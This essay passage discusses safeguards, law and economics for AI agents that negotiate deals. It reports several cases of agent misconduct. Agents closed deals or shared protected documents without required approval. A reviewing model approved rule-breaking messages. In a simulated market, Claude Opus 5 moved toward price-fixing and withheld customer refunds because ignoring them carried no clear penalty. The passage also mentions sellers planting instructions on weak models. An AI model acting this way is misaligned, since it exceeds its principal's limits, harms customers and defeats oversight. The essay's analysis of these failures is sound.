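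Some developers have a second model review messages before they are sent. Nakatsu and Wang (2026), in *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, compared such a reviewer with a check in code. Sales agents run by Gemini 2.5 Pro tried to get a meeting with a simulated executive. The executive kept demanding that they break their rules by opening a link and signing a confidentiality agreement. Without help, the agents never escaped this deadlock in five runs.

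In another five runs, the software deleted the agents' conversation history and had the model write a new message. The reviewing model approved four of these messages, but the code check rejected all five for lacking required content. The software then sent a prewritten message, which got the meeting every time. This success is less impressive because the researchers had written the message to satisfy the simulated executive's known rules. The test shows that a model reviewer can approve messages that break a fixed requirement, so rules that code can check shouldn't depend on a model's judgement.

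Code also needs to enforce any rule that a person must approve deals above a set sum. In Liu's test, agents closed a deal that required permission, or shared a protected document, without asking first in 2–23% of negotiations, depending on the model. Software can hold the deal until the person answers. It should also show the person the counterpart's actual offer, since an agent can ask for approval of an amount that nobody has offered.

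No experiment here tests which approval threshold is right, or whether busy people read what they approve. In Liu's simulation, asking the principal took one turn and always got an answer. Total spending also needs a cap, because an agent that can spend up to $100 per deal without approval can still make fifty bad purchases of $90. A shop needs a minimum selling price as well, since a limit on purchases doesn't stop an agent from selling stock for too little.

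Testing against scripted counterparts can reveal many of these faults before any money is at stake. Liu checked that the benchmark penalizes both weakness and stubbornness. A program that accepted the first offer broke its principal's limit in 99% of scenarios, and one that never conceded made the counterpart walk away in 97%.

But an agent's results against scripted counterparts may not predict its results against others. When Nguyen and colleagues replaced their scripted trucking companies with language models playing the same characters, the broker's deal rate with the most stubborn type rose from 4.4% to 52.9%. With companies that waited until the deadline to concede, it fell from 100% to 71.6%. A firm should therefore test its agent against several kinds of counterpart, including people. None of these studies checked whether a good test score predicts fewer losses in real sales.

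### Who answers for the result

An agent's deal can bind a principal who never saw it. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act also protects contracts made by electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. A buyer is therefore unlikely to escape a purchase just because the agent overpaid. In the European Union, the Electronic Commerce Directive requires member states to allow electronic contracts but leaves most questions about an agent's mistakes to national law. None of these laws establishes whether a customer can recover a loss from the company that supplied the agent.

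At least one firm has already tried to blame its software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a man booked flights after his grandmother's death, relying on the airline's chatbot's advice that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Civil Resolution Tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument, held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

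The decision isn't a binding precedent, even in Canada, and the chatbot was giving information, not bargaining. But the reasoning applies easily to a seller's agent that misstates a refund policy or the condition of a bicycle. A firm that deploys such an agent is much better placed than its customers to check what the agent tells them.

Consumer law may also restrict bluffs that the lawyers' rule would allow. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices in commerce. The commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and it matters to the consumer's decision. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans misleading claims by businesses about matters such as price, even factually correct ones, if they are likely to change a consumer's decision to buy. It also specifically bans rushing consumers by falsely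 claiming that an offer will be available for only a very limited time.

Whether a false "this is my lowest price" breaks these rules would depend on the circumstances. The EU directive protects consumers from businesses, so it doesn't cover a shopper's agent that lies about its budget, though general fraud law may still apply. Both tests depend on how a claim affects a consumer, and courts will have to decide how to apply them when only the consumer's software reads the claim.

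An agent that knows the law may still not follow it. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulated market run by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5 recognised that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later moved towards similar coordination by proposing price floors. It also paid customers only $8.54 in refunds over six runs, and in one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails carried no clear penalty. GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 in refunds and still won. The customers were simulated, but a real firm could not defend withholding refunds by saying it had told its agent to maximise profit.

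### Unequal agents and the cost of an arms race

Because better models got better prices in Project Deal, buyers and sellers both have a reason to pay for them. Suppose a better agent costs $3 and moves the price of the bicycle $5 in its user's favor when the other side has an ordinary agent. With ordinary agents on both sides, the price is $50 and each side gains $10. If only the buyer upgrades, the buyer gains $12 after paying for the agent, and the seller's gain falls to $5. If the seller upgrades too, the price returns to $50 and each side gains $7 after paying for its agent. Each side is better off upgrading whatever the other does, but when both upgrade, each ends up with $3 less than if neither had.

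In the example, a better agent changes only the price. In Project Deal, people with stronger agents also made more deals, some of which might not have happened otherwise. Spending on agents is wasteful only to the extent that it shifts money from one side to the other.

The Business Times' *When AI agents haggle, who gets stuck with the bill?* describes how the columnist's agent, Meta's Muse, offered to phone an internet provider and ask for the team that persuades customers not to leave. One such call may save a customer money, but a provider that received thousands could raise its standard price to pay for the discounts, and customers without an agent would then pay more.

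Disclosure duties are one possible response, and some already exist. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design AI systems that talk directly to people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. EU consumer law requires online traders to tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price. Neither duty covers how good an agent is or whether it may bluff.

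Project Deal suggested that people can't easily notice a bad deal on their own, which is the argument for going further. If sellers had to disclose that their agents may misstate a minimum price, a buyer or the buyer's agent could give less weight to the stated minimum. Disclosure would also give firms a commercial reason to forbid such misstatements.

However, telling a seller which model a shopper uses can backfire. The seller could hold out longer against a weak model or plant an instruction known to work on it. It would be safer to tell only the shopper which model is acting for them and who pays its supplier. Test results for each model could still be published to help shoppers choose a better agent, without revealing which model a particular shopper uses.
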